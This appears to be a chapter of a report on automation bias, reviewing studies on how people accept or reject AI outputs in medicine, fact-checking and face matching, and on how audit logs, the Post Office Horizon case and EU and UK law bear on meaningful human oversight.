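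A loss of skill may also have little effect on final results while the system works. Suppose an AI marks 90 of 100 polyps and a doctor accepts every mark. If the doctor can find 80% of polyps unaided, and does equally well on the ten unmarked ones, together they find 98. If the doctor's rate drops to 70%, they still find 97. But when the AI is unavailable, the doctor finds 70 instead of 80. In practice, the polyps an AI misses may also be harder for people to see.

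There is little evidence on how well people catch AI errors after long use. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) studied an AI deployment among dosimetrists, who plan radiation treatment for cancer patients. After six months, participants said their manual planning and quality-checking had declined, and some began to follow the AI even when their experience suggested otherwise. The researchers also asked a couple of dosimetrists to draw up a plan without AI as an informal exercise, but the study did not measure how many errors people missed.

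*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times and reported that their "verification competence" eroded, but it measured their confidence in checking AI answers. People who have learned how often an AI is wrong may become less confident without becoming worse at checking.

Some apparent loss of skill may be unfamiliarity with a particular piece of work. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a small observational study of programmers using AI, people who had written the critical code themselves went straight to the right file. One programmer stopped the AI when its reasoning went wrong but later could not find a small bug in the finished code. Two others had typed very little of their code but worked just as fast, because their team's instructions made the AI use structures they already knew. Another kept up by reading the name of every function the AI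 generated. For these programmers, knowing how the code fitted together seemed to matter more than having written it.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why the gap in the evidence persists. Controlled experiments can measure what people learn, but not at the scale of real deployments. Usage records cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they can do without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately, which would help detect deskilling. Testing directly whether operators catch errors would also require planted errors. Researchers could randomly assign equally skilled operators to work with or without a system for a year, then give both groups the same wrong outputs and compare how many they reject.

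## Trials of accuracy figures, uncertainty, explanations and training

An operator who is good at the task can sometimes see without help that an output is wrong. Employers and software makers can also tell operators how often the system is right, or how likely it is to be right about a particular case. Researchers have tested this kind of information, along with training and changes to the order in which people see information. A remedy works only if people reject more wrong outputs without rejecting too many right ones, and many trials measure only part of this.

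### Three kinds of knowledge

For a dermatologist who uses an AI to judge skin lesions, *knowledge of the task* includes what a melanoma looks like. *Knowledge of the system* covers the AI's training data, overall accuracy and known weaknesses, such as poor results on dark skin. *Knowledge of the case in hand* here means how uncertain the AI is about the particular lesion.

An overall accuracy figure applies equally to every output. A dermatologist who assumed that an AI was right 60% of the time and learns that it is right 80% of the time has reason to accept more of its outputs, but the figure gives them no way to choose which. We would therefore expect it to raise acceptance of both right and wrong outputs. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people followed an AI more when the researchers implied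 that it was highly accurate and less when they implied that it was not, although its actual accuracy stayed the same.

To reject wrong outputs selectively, the dermatologist needs something that differs between right and wrong ones, such as their own reading of the lesion, a known weakness of the AI that applies to this patient, or a confidence score that tends to be lower when the AI is wrong. A general accuracy figure might still help indirectly if it makes people examine the lesion more carefully and use what they already know.

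### Accuracy labels

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested how people use information about an AI system's quality. Over 30 rounds, 330 participants judged skin lesions, loan applications and hotel reviews. Each time, they could make the decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones only about 15%. A third of the bad systems had a high accuracy label because they had done well in tests, but poor training data made them unreliable on new cases.

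Some participants saw the accuracy labels and others saw only the systems' names. The labels did not measurably change how often people delegated, but people who saw them chose better systems. Participants with labels got about 1.2 more decisions right in every ten when three of the ten systems were bad, and about 0.8 more when six were bad. When nine were bad, the gain was small enough to be due to chance.

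The label became less informative as bad systems became more common:

| Bad systems out of ten | Systems with a high label | Good systems among these | Average accuracy of systems with a high label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 81% |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 65% |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 34% |

Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own, so when nine systems were bad, participants should have refused even systems with a high label. Participants knew what share of bad systems had high labels and could have worked this out by counting the low labels, but they still delegated far too often. A hospital that buys a system because of its good test results faces a similar problem if it doesn't know how many systems with good test results fail on real patients.

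A further 30 participants saw both the accuracy and the data quality of every system. Nine of the ten systems were bad, but these participants could always identify the good one. Full information almost eliminated the use of bad systems, but participants relied too little on the good one. They delegated only 57.7% of their decisions and, as a result, got about five fewer answers right out of 30 than they could have.

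Experience did little to make up for a lack of labels. Participants learned after every decision whether it was right, yet their estimates of how many systems were bad did not significantly improve. The market changed after every round, so participants could not find a good system and keep using it, which a real operator might do.

The experiment is better evidence about how people choose a system than about whether they challenge its outputs. Participants had to delegate before seeing the AI's answer, so they could not compare it with the evidence and reject it. In most workplaces, a manager chooses the system and the operator works with its outputs.

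### Warnings about error

In Vicente and Matute's three experiments, people could see the evidence and the AI's answer together. In the first, 175 students did the task described earlier, diagnosing an invented disease from dark and light cells. The aim was to test whether the wording of an accuracy figure matters. One group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. The AI was in fact wrong about 17% of the time, always on samples with 40% dark cells.

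| What the group read | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on similarly difficult samples where the AI was right | Later errors on the first type of sample, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Nothing | 29% | 5% | 19% |

The difference between the "20% wrong" group and the group that read nothing was statistically significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase, as the group that read nothing came to follow the AI more. The difference between the two wordings could be due to chance. Vicente and Matute cite earlier work by Kim and Song in which any accuracy figure made people less likely to accept an AI's recommendations and the wording made no difference. The evidence that organisations should state the error rate instead of the accuracy is therefore weak, although doing so takes no extra effort.

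The second experiment replaced the figure with a general statement that AI can be biased and make mistakes. Among 198 people, those who read the statement made errors on about 17% of the samples that the AI got wrong, compared with about 30% for those who did not read it. In the third experiment, described earlier, the gap between the groups during the AI-assisted phase was only three percentage points. A general warning may therefore reduce these errors by a fair amount or hardly at all.

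The warnings did not noticeably increase errors where the AI was right, which seems to contradict the idea that general information moves both acceptance rates together. This is probably because of the task. People working without AI rarely misclassified the samples that the AI got wrong, so almost anyone who looked properly could see the right answer. A warning that makes people look is very effective for such a task. It would help a caseworker checking a risk score less, because the caseworker may read the whole file and still not know whether the score is right.

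None of the groups learned that the AI failed on only one type of sample. With that information, a participant could have concentrated on ten of the 60 samples and accepted the AI's answer on the other 50. A participant who knows only that the overall error rate is 17% has reason to doubt all 60 answers equally. Organisations that know where a system fails would probably help operators more by telling them this than by repeating that AI makes mistakes.

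### How sure the system is about this case

Many systems can attach a probability to each output. Suppose a system is right in 75 of 100 cases. It reports 90% confidence in 50 of them and is right in 45, and reports 60% confidence in the other 50 and is right in 30. This is *calibrated confidence*, meaning that it matches how often the system is right. An operator who is right 70% of the time in both groups can accept the 50 confident outputs and decide the rest alone. That gives 45 + 35 = 80 correct decisions, compared with 75 for the system alone and 70 for the operator alone.

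Now suppose the confidence labels are reversed, so that the system is right in only 30 of the 50 cases where it reports 90% confidence. The same strategy then gives 30 + 35 = 65 correct decisions, fewer than if the operator had ignored the system. The system's overall accuracy is still 75%, so the operator could not detect the problem from an accuracy figure.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested this with 184 people, who each solved logic puzzles with both well-calibrated and badly calibrated confidence scores. Accuracy rose by 20% with the well-calibrated scores and by only 2% with the badly calibrated ones. People relied on the scores even when they were misleading, often accepting wrong recommendations that came with high confidence and rejecting right ones that came with low confidence.

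Participants also found the system more useful when it expressed high confidence. A software company that wants satisfied customers therefore has some incentive to inflate its system's confidence scores. Users might eventually notice, but only if they learn which outputs were wrong. Before giving doctors the scores, a hospital could compare them with its own patients' outcomes, and it could repeat the comparison when the patients or the software change.

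### What people do with a good probability

Even when probabilities are calibrated, people still have to combine them with their own judgement. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied how people do this by asking them to decide whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers adjusted these estimates to match how often such statements were true. Participants could search the web and earned money for accuracy.

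In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI expressed certainty than when it gave a 50% chance. It makes sense to spend less time checking where an error is less likely, so this difference isn't necessarily a sign of complacency.

The participants' bigger mistake was to overrule the AI when its predictions were fairly certain. Whenever its stated probability was below about 33% or above about 69%, they would have done better to follow it. They improved on the AI when its predictions were uncertain. At a stated probability of 50%, where following the AI was no better than tossing a coin, they were right 62% of the time.

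Agarwal and colleagues then tested five arrangements on a new group, who judged 40 statements each.

| Arrangement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| People decide without the AI | 68.9% |
| People decide after seeing the AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
| People decide after seeing one of three probabilities | 72.5% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without it | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% |

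Showing people the AI's probabilities helped them, but they still did slightly worse than the AI alone, which would have scored 73.3%. The best results came from using people only for the uncertain cases, and showing them the probability in those cases made almost no further difference. Agarwal and Moehring, with other colleagues, recommended a similar division of labour for radiologists.

Rounding the AI's probability to one of three values (24%, 57% or 81%) worked as well as giving the exact figure. A simple display may therefore be enough if each level is accurate. But participants saw numbers in every arrangement, so the result does not show whether red, yellow and green lights would have the same effect.

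Seeing the AI's probability reduced people's effort only modestly overall. They spent an average of 44.6 seconds on each statement when they saw it and 48.3 when they didn't, and consulted outside sources for 63% of statements compared with 69%. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this loss of effort did little harm. People gave the AI too little weight mainly because they trusted their own information too much. Statements they declared definitely false were true 29% of the time.

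The radiologist study instead attributed the problem to too little confidence in the AI. The difference matters for training, because evidence of the AI's accuracy should help people who underrate it, while people who overrate themselves may need a record of their own mistakes.

Effort may fall further in other jobs. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Dell'Acqua in which more precise AI assessments reduced people's effort by nearly 40%, and people did better overall with less precise ones. Better systems also leave people less to add. In their August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, the best combination of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. This may not hold for work where people have information the AI lacks.

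### A traffic light for chatbot diagnoses

A chatbot usually gives its diagnosis without a reliable probability that it is correct. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a substitute for this probability with 72 physicians already trained in using AI. The physicians worked through six written cases and could open a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

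Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating and a coloured light. For the rating, the researchers prompted three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself) to give a confidence score for the recommendation, and averaged the scores. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%.

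Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the same team's earlier trial, flawed recommendations had lowered scores by 11.6 points. If the cases in both trials were equally hard, the cues recovered about two-thirds of that loss, but the interval is wide and the true share could be much smaller.

The trial can't show which part of the display helped, because the same physicians saw all of it. The benchmark figure may have reminded them that ChatGPT makes mistakes, as Vicente and Matute's warnings did. The lights may have shown them which recommendations to check. Or the busier screen may just have slowed them down. To separate these effects, researchers would need one group with no cue, one with only the benchmark figure, one with only the ratings and lights, and one with everything. The difference would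 matter to a hospital because a benchmark figure costs almost nothing to display, while the lights require running several models on every case.

The score also combines all six cases, so it could have risen because physicians rejected more of the flawed recommendations, trusted the sound ones more, or both. Separate scores for flawed and sound recommendations would show whether the cues made physicians more discerning or only more cautious.

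The lights probably worked better on planted errors than they would on ChatGPT's own mistakes. GPT-5.1 had not produced the planted errors, so there was no particular reason for it to give them high confidence ratings. It may give its own mistakes high ratings, and models trained on similar material may do the same. Suppose the lights turn red for 90% of planted errors but only 40% of genuine ones. Physicians who had learned to rely on the lights would then miss many genuine errors because an orange or green light reassured them.

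### Explanations that persuade

An explanation can also help an operator judge whether a particular output is right, but only if explanations of wrong outputs look different from those of right ones. For example, a radiologist might see from the explanation that the AI has mistaken a rib for a tumour. If the AI can give equally plausible reasons for a right and a wrong diagnosis, its reasons mainly make people more willing to accept both, as explanations did in the used-car experiment described at the start.

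In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), an early study of lung nodules, radiologists judged how malignant nodules were with help from a model that could score visible features and show typical examples. Their accuracy rose with the amount of explanation when the model was right, but the explanations could also convince them when it was wrong. The radiologists saw only a CT image and none of the patient's history, so they had less information to check the model against than they would at work.

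In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The others saw either GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to a single diagnosis. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's errors or add any of their own.

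| What radiologists saw | Cases GPT-4 got right | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 15 of 20 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 13 of 20 (first on the list) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | 91–94% | 30% |

The rates are ranges because they varied with whether the explanation was correct. For the ranked list, "followed" means the radiologist chose the first diagnosis.

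Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points ahead of those without AI and 7.2 ahead of those who saw the diagnosis with little explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify the model's errors. Their data offer little support for this, because participants followed wrong diagnoses about equally often with detailed reasoning and with hardly any. Participants also followed right diagnoses slightly more often when the step-by-step reasoning contained errors (94%) than when it was sound (91%), which suggests that they were not checking the reasoning closely.

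Step-by-step reasoning had an advantage partly because GPT-4 was right more often when the researchers asked it to reason that way. To allow for this, Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. In those cases, radiologists scored 94% with step-by-step reasoning, 96% with the ranked list and 90% with the diagnosis alone. Reasoning no longer had an advantage over the list, although these were also the cases in which the format could make the least difference.

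The ranked list gives clearer evidence that a format can make people accept errors. Radiologists followed a wrong first suggestion more than twice as often as a wrong single diagnosis. In three of the seven cases with a wrong first suggestion, the correct diagnosis was lower on the same list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five makes people feel they have seen all the possibilities, so they stop looking for others. Each format had only four to seven wrong diagnoses, not always in the same cases, so a few persuasive errors could have produced much of the difference.

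Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, suggest why explanations can both help and harm. In their experiment, 200 people classified prices with an AI's advice, and some saw which features had influenced each recommendation. People who found the AI more transparent were less likely to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. But they also considered it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and people with those attitudes gave up right answers more often. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not the attitudes, so other differences between people may account for part of the pattern.

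The pattern did not hold for the AI's correct recommendations. Explanations may therefore increase trust without helping people to correct their own mistakes. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which adding explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. An organisation should test a particular explanation on real errors before assuming it will help.

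### Training and expertise

Training people in AI may make them defer to it more if it gives them only a little knowledge. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a survey experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task in a national security setting, with a human or AI decision aid. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to using it. Those with a little more knowledge tended towards automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most.

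If this pattern holds for operators, a short introductory course could move sceptical staff into the group most inclined to over-rely on AI. But the researchers did not assign people to learn about AI, and those who knew more probably also differed in education, occupation and attitude. The survey therefore can't show that teaching people more about AI would produce the same pattern.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that participants from the United States Military Academy had better-calibrated views of AI than the general public and were less susceptible to automation bias. It argues that general training in decision-making, together with training in AI, can reduce that bias. But the academy selects its students, and they know more about military decisions than most civilians do, so the comparison can't show whether training in AI made the difference. The comparison also concerns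 individuals, whereas a commander might defer to a system because of a decision made higher up.

The better evidence suggests that knowledge of the task helps people resist AI errors more than knowledge of AI does. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong mammogram ratings more often than their colleagues, and radiologists reading chest X-rays benefited from clinical histories that the AI did not have. A 20-hour course on AI did not stop physicians from accepting a chatbot's errors, and the Greek teachers who felt confident with technology deferred most to harsh AI grades. However, experience did not fully protect anyone, and no trial here randomly assigned some people to learn more about the task and others to learn more about AI.

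Practice on a system's known errors could combine the two. Trainee radiologists might read scans on which the AI had failed, see its mistakes and learn what they have in common. None of the studies in this section tested this. The nearest evidence comes from experiments, cited by Vicente and Matute, in which people who saw an AI fail early followed it less. Vicente and Matute warn that a bad start can also make people too reluctant to use the AI. For this reason, they kept its errors out of the first ten samples in their own experiments.

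A trial would have to check that trainees had not simply learned to distrust the system in general. The practice would also need to include many correct outputs, so that trainees learned how the system's failures differ from its successes and did not overestimate how often it fails.

### Deciding before seeing the output

Organisations can also have operators decide before they see the AI's output, but the experiment with dermatologists suggested that this might make people resist good advice as well as bad.

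Kokje and colleagues compared the two orders. Participants looked at pairs of photographs and decided whether both showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one condition they saw the AI's answer alongside the photographs. In another they decided first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. Those who decided first were less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they accepted right advice. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions.

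In an experiment with 80 participants, letting people choose whether to see the AI's verdict had the opposite effect. They followed the AI more often when they had asked for its verdict, perhaps because they asked when they were unsure. When they could instead ask for a rating of how similar the two faces were, they followed the AI less but were no more accurate than with the plain verdict. A similarity rating of 75% is specific to the case, but it does not mean the AI has a 75% chance of being right, and people may not have known how to use it.

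With an accurate system, deciding first adds more errors than it prevents if it reduces acceptance of right and wrong outputs equally. Suppose an AI is right in 925 of 1,000 pairs and a person working alone is right in 80% of cases, whether or not the AI is. They disagree on 245 pairs, and the AI is right on 185 of those. If deciding first makes the person ten percentage points less likely to switch to the AI's answer, it prevents 6 errors and adds about 18. To prevent as many errors as it adds, it would have to reduce acceptance of wrong outputs about three times as much as acceptance of right ones.

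The timing of advice may matter even more in diagnosis than in face matching. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions clearly improved physicians' accuracy when given before the physicians had formed a hypothesis, but helped very little afterwards. An early suggestion can introduce a disease that the physician would never have considered, whereas people matching faces already know the only two possible answers.

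An operator's first decision adds no information about whether the AI's output is right, beyond showing the operator that they disagree. Asking for a first decision could work better if the AI also gave calibrated confidence, because an operator who disagreed would then know whether that confidence was 55% or 99%. It may also be worth some loss of accuracy where one kind of error is much worse than the other, such as when wrongly accepting a "match" could let someone cross a border on a stolen passport.

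## Audit logs and the legal duty to show that a person decided

An operator's first judgement is useful later only if someone recorded it. Most override records leave it out, along with the data behind the output and the time the operator spent on the case. An *audit log*, a stored record of the system's inputs and outputs and what the operator then did, can include all of this. Operators, supervisors and affected people need different parts of the log. An organisation may also need it to persuade a regulator or court that a person made the decision.

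### What a log has to contain

| What the log records | What people can do with it |
|---|---|
| Input data and their source | The operator can compare them with the file, and the affected person can dispute a false entry |
| System version | A supervisor can find every other case that a faulty version handled |
| Output and stated uncertainty | A supervisor can check whether outputs with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time |
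| Operator's judgement before seeing the output | A supervisor can tell deference from agreement |
| Time spent | A supervisor can spot decisions too quick for anyone to have read the file |
| Final decision | A supervisor can count overrides and see which way they go |
| Reasons | The affected person can answer them, and an appeal official can test them |
| Later outcome | An auditor can estimate how often the system and the operator were right |

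In the earlier example, a benefits claimant's fraud score was based on a debt that belongs to someone else with the same name. Suppose the score was 82 out of 100, and the log records that the debt came from a credit agency and that the system matched it by name alone. The caseworker first entered "no concern", then saw the score, stopped the payment 40 seconds later and gave "high risk" as the reason.

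If the source of the debt had been on the screen, the caseworker could have compared dates of birth before stopping the payment. The claimant can now dispute the debt itself, which is much easier than disputing a score of 82. A supervisor can see that the caseworker changed their mind within 40 seconds and gave no reason except the score, which is good evidence of deference. The supervisor can also look for everyone else whom this version of the system matched to a debt by name alone. That search might correct hundreds of cases, whereas a successful appeal would correct only one. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025) likewise warn in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* that individual complaints may not fix a systemic fault unless somebody aggregates them.

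The log must also keep old values when someone changes them. Some pretrial officers in Virginia altered a defendant's answers until the risk tool gave the recommendation they wanted. If the log kept only the final answers, these officers would appear to have agreed with the tool. Researchers need old data too. They could study the faulty child-welfare scores in Allegheny County only because the records let them work out what the tool should have displayed.

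### Two offices with the same override rate

Even a detailed log can't show how well operators catch errors unless someone finds out which outputs were wrong. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 outputs, 40 of them wrong, and each overrides 30. Every case has two possible answers, so overriding a wrong output corrects it.

| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
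| Wrong outputs caught | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| Right outputs overturned | 5 | 28 |
| Errors in final decisions | 20 | 66 |

Each office would have made 40 errors if it had accepted every prediction. The first office's overrides reduced its errors to 20, and the second's increased them to 66. The log provides only weak evidence of this difference, because the second office's staff may have spent as long on each case and written equally sensible reasons.

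In some kinds of work, later outcomes can show which outputs were wrong. If a system flags a tax return as incomplete and the missing form turns up in the file, the output was wrong. In bail and other decisions based on risk scores, a single outcome can seldom show whether the score was wrong.

An independent expert could instead re-examine the 30 overrides in each office. The expert would find 25 good ones in the first office and two in the second, enough to show that the second office's overrides are doing harm. This check would miss the errors that staff accepted, 15 among the first office's 970 accepted outputs and 38 among the second's. On average, a random check of 100 accepted outputs would find one or two errors in the first office and about four in the second, a difference that chance could easily hide.

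Planted errors reveal it much faster. If a supervisor inserts 20 wrong outputs that resemble the real ones, we would expect the first office to catch 12 or 13 and the second to catch one. The supervisor knows from the start which outputs are wrong, so she doesn't have to wait for outcomes or pay an expert to review hundreds of correct decisions.

### Horizon and the missing records

In the Post Office Horizon scandal, people who were sure a computer was wrong could not prove it because someone else held the records. Horizon was ordinary accounting software, not AI. Fujitsu supplied it, and the Post Office began installing it in British branches in 1999. The sub-postmasters who ran the branches entered their transactions, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock they should have. When a branch had a shortfall, the Post Office generally held the sub-postmaster responsible. It prosecuted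 about 700 people on the basis of Horizon's figures.

In December 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could and did cause shortfalls in branch accounts. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by legislation in 2024.

Many sub-postmasters were willing to challenge the figures, and they knew their own branches well. But the reports they could print did not contain a full record of what Horizon had done. Fujitsu held the detailed audit data, and under its contract, the Post Office had to pay extra if it made more than a set number of requests for the data each year. Fujitsu also kept a list of known errors that sub-postmasters could not see, and its staff could alter branch accounts remotely.

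Horizon also had no button for disputing a shortfall, so sub-postmasters who disagreed had to call a helpline. For much of the period, a sub-postmaster had to pay the money or agree to settle it with the Post Office before the branch could start its next trading period. The system therefore recorded an acceptance even when the sub-postmaster thought the figure was wrong, much as an override database records a reluctant caseworker as agreeing with a score.

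Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called for help repeatedly as his shortfalls grew. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. He defended himself without a lawyer, lost in 2007, and went bankrupt after the court ordered him to pay costs of about £321,000. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The evidence Castleton needed was in records held by the Post Office and Fujitsu. It eventually took a group action by 555 claimants, with lawyers and a computing expert, to obtain and analyse enough of those records.

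Much of the data already existed, so better record-keeping alone would not have saved Castleton. He also needed a right to see the data, someone independent to interpret it, and a way to register his dispute before the shortfall became a debt.

### A police system designed for correction

Maoro and Geierhos (2025), in *Contestable AI for criminal intelligence analysis*, tried to build such features in from the start. Their prototype reads German police reports and marks the type of crime and the people, places, times and objects involved. It then links them, for example a man to a gun or a gang to a street. An investigator could use it to search thousands of reports without reading each one.

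General lists of contestability requirements mostly concern systems that decide something about a person, such as a loan. Maoro and Geierhos adapted them to a system that extracts information:

- *Correction*: investigators can change any output. If they correct a marked person or place, the system predicts the links again, and the investigator has to review the new ones.
- *Logging*: the system stores its own predictions and each user's changes as separate versions. An auditor could use them to count how often people correct each type of output.
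- *Explanation*: the prototype displays confidence scores and the marked-up text. It doesn't calculate which words influenced each prediction, because that would take a lot of computing and would reveal little about most of the outputs.
- *Performance information*: users and outside bodies should be able to learn about the training data, test results and the system's role in an investigation.

Investigators don't have to justify a correction. A report with 50 marked items has 1,225 possible pairs (50 × 49 ÷ 2), and although the system discards impossible combinations, it still makes thousands of predictions for each report. Requiring an explanation for every change would soon discourage investigators from making any. Without explanations, though, a later reader can see what an investigator changed but not why. It might be better to require reasons only when an output goes into a warrant application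 or another agency's file.

The performance figures show why investigators need to be able to make corrections. The system averaged 0.77 on a scale where 1 means it found every link and invented none. It did worst at identifying when one thing contains another and who was where at what time. An investigator checking an alibi would care most about the second, so the average would be a poor guide to how far to trust the system. The test used only a small part of the 751 reports that the researchers had labelled by hand.

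Maoro and Geierhos set aside most of the rights that suspects might have against the system, arguing that it only structures text and that an investigator takes responsibility for any accusation. Angela Lipps's arrest is a reason to doubt this, since the face-recognition software in her case only produced a match. In Birmingham, commanders copied a football match that Copilot had invented from one document to another without its source. A log could prevent this only if each extracted claim kept its link to the original text wherever it was copied.

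The prototype is a proof of concept. It used reports the police had published for the press, which contain no suspects' names, and only the researchers took part in the design. We therefore don't know whether investigators would correct its mistakes or come to accept them.

Moreira and colleagues propose a scale for how open a system is to challenge, based on eight properties, including traceability. An organisation gives itself zero to two points for each of five aspects of traceability, including how detailed the records are, how long it keeps them and whether it tracks errors. This checklist could help a buyer compare products. But both offices in the example above could use the same software and get the same score, even though one catches 25 errors and the other catches two.

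### What logs can miss

A log is useful only to someone who can interpret it. Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, interviewed 17 people who work in US public defence about challenging forensic software, including face recognition, gunshot detection and programs that analyse DNA mixtures. The interviewees had trouble finding out how developers built the software and how the police used it, struggled to find experts, and faced judges and jurors who did not view the software critically. A public defender who received a complete log might therefore still lack an expert to explain it or a court willing to question the software.

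Officials can lack the same knowledge. The University of Groningen's *AI adrift between regulation and implementation of AI in criminal procedure* gives the example of RisCanvi, a tool that has predicted reoffending in Catalonia since 2009. Its designers meant it for teams trained to interpret it, but judges and prosecutors without that training also receive its results. Extra fields in a log won't help these officials much unless someone explains what the fields mean.

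Operators who have not examined a case can also create a record that looks careful to a supervisor who reads only the log. They can tick "reviewed", leave a file open while they do something else, or paste in the same reason each time. A judgement entered before the system's answer appears is harder to fake, but an operator who knows the answer is coming may enter the first thing that comes to mind.

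Monitoring may encourage staff to change what gets recorded without reviewing AI outputs more carefully. If managers track the time spent on each case, staff can simply take longer. If managers count overrides, staff can override a few harmless cases or, like some officers in Virginia, express their disagreement in other ways. Operators may also worry that a log will be used against them. A radiologist who notes a suspicious shadow, then drops the concern after seeing the AI's all-clear, leaves written proof of having noticed the shadow. But monitoring can help if it targets the right thing, as it did when Skitka's volunteers were held accountable for overall accuracy.

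None of the trials described so far compared operators with and without logs, so the case for logs rests on argument and on failures such as Horizon. A trial could randomly assign offices to keep their usual records, a full log that operators can see while deciding, or a full log that only supervisors review. Researchers could plant the same errors in every office and count the wrong outputs that staff caught and the right ones they overturned. If only the visible log helped, operators would probably be using its information. If both logs helped equally, the cause might be that operators knew someone was watching.

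### The European Union's requirements

Three articles of the EU's AI Act cover logs and human oversight for high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, public benefits and policing. Article 12 requires the systems to record events automatically. Article 14 requires developers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

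The Act, as passed in 2024, set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and policing, and to August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products. An organisation should check the latest timetable for its type of system.

Article 14 mentions automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Overseers must be able to stay aware of this tendency, understand the system's limitations, and disregard or reverse its output. These requirements cover both the willingness and the ability to challenge the output. But awareness may not be enough, since general warnings about AI error had uneven results in Vicente and Matute's experiments.

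For most systems, Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs that help to identify risks and monitor performance, but it does not list the operator's first judgement, the time spent or the reasons for a decision. An employer could comply with a log that shows what the software did but not whether anyone considered its output. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. If a court learns after two years whether a defendant reoffended, the log of the original prediction may already have been deleted.

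Article 12 sets more specific requirements for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Their logs must record when someone used the system, which database it searched, which images led to a match and who verified the result. Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can lift this requirement for policing and border control where it would be disproportionate.

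These records would have helped in a case like Lipps's, where one police force relied on another agency's search. The second person would probably have helped less, because another officer's view that the faces look alike adds little. A record of what evidence the officers had besides the photograph would be more useful.

### Britain's gap for AI-assisted decisions

British data protection law has stronger safeguards for fully automated decisions than for those with meaningful human involvement. Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that Article 22C of the UK GDPR has applied since 5 February 2026 to significant decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data. People affected by such a decision have the right to receive information about it, put their side, have a human intervene and contest the result. These specific rights don't apply if there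 was meaningful human involvement, even when an AI materially influenced the outcome.

This leaves out decisions in which operators can defer to an algorithm. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) describes automation bias as most relevant to government decisions where an official works alongside an automated process. An organisation can also avoid the safeguards by adding a person who is meaningfully involved in the process.

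According to AUSPUBLAW's *Struggling to combat the code* (2025), a government body's statement that it had meaningful human oversight is "virtually impossible for a claimant to disprove", because the body has nearly all the information. That comment was about the previous version of the law, but the new version makes a similar distinction. Government departments also often refuse freedom of information requests about automated systems, arguing that disclosure would help people commit fraud or evade immigration control.

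The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many employers that automate recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it, according to Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. A sample of 30 employers isn't enough to show how common this is, but a log of what recruiters read and for how long would at least let an employer find out whether its own decisions are solely automated.

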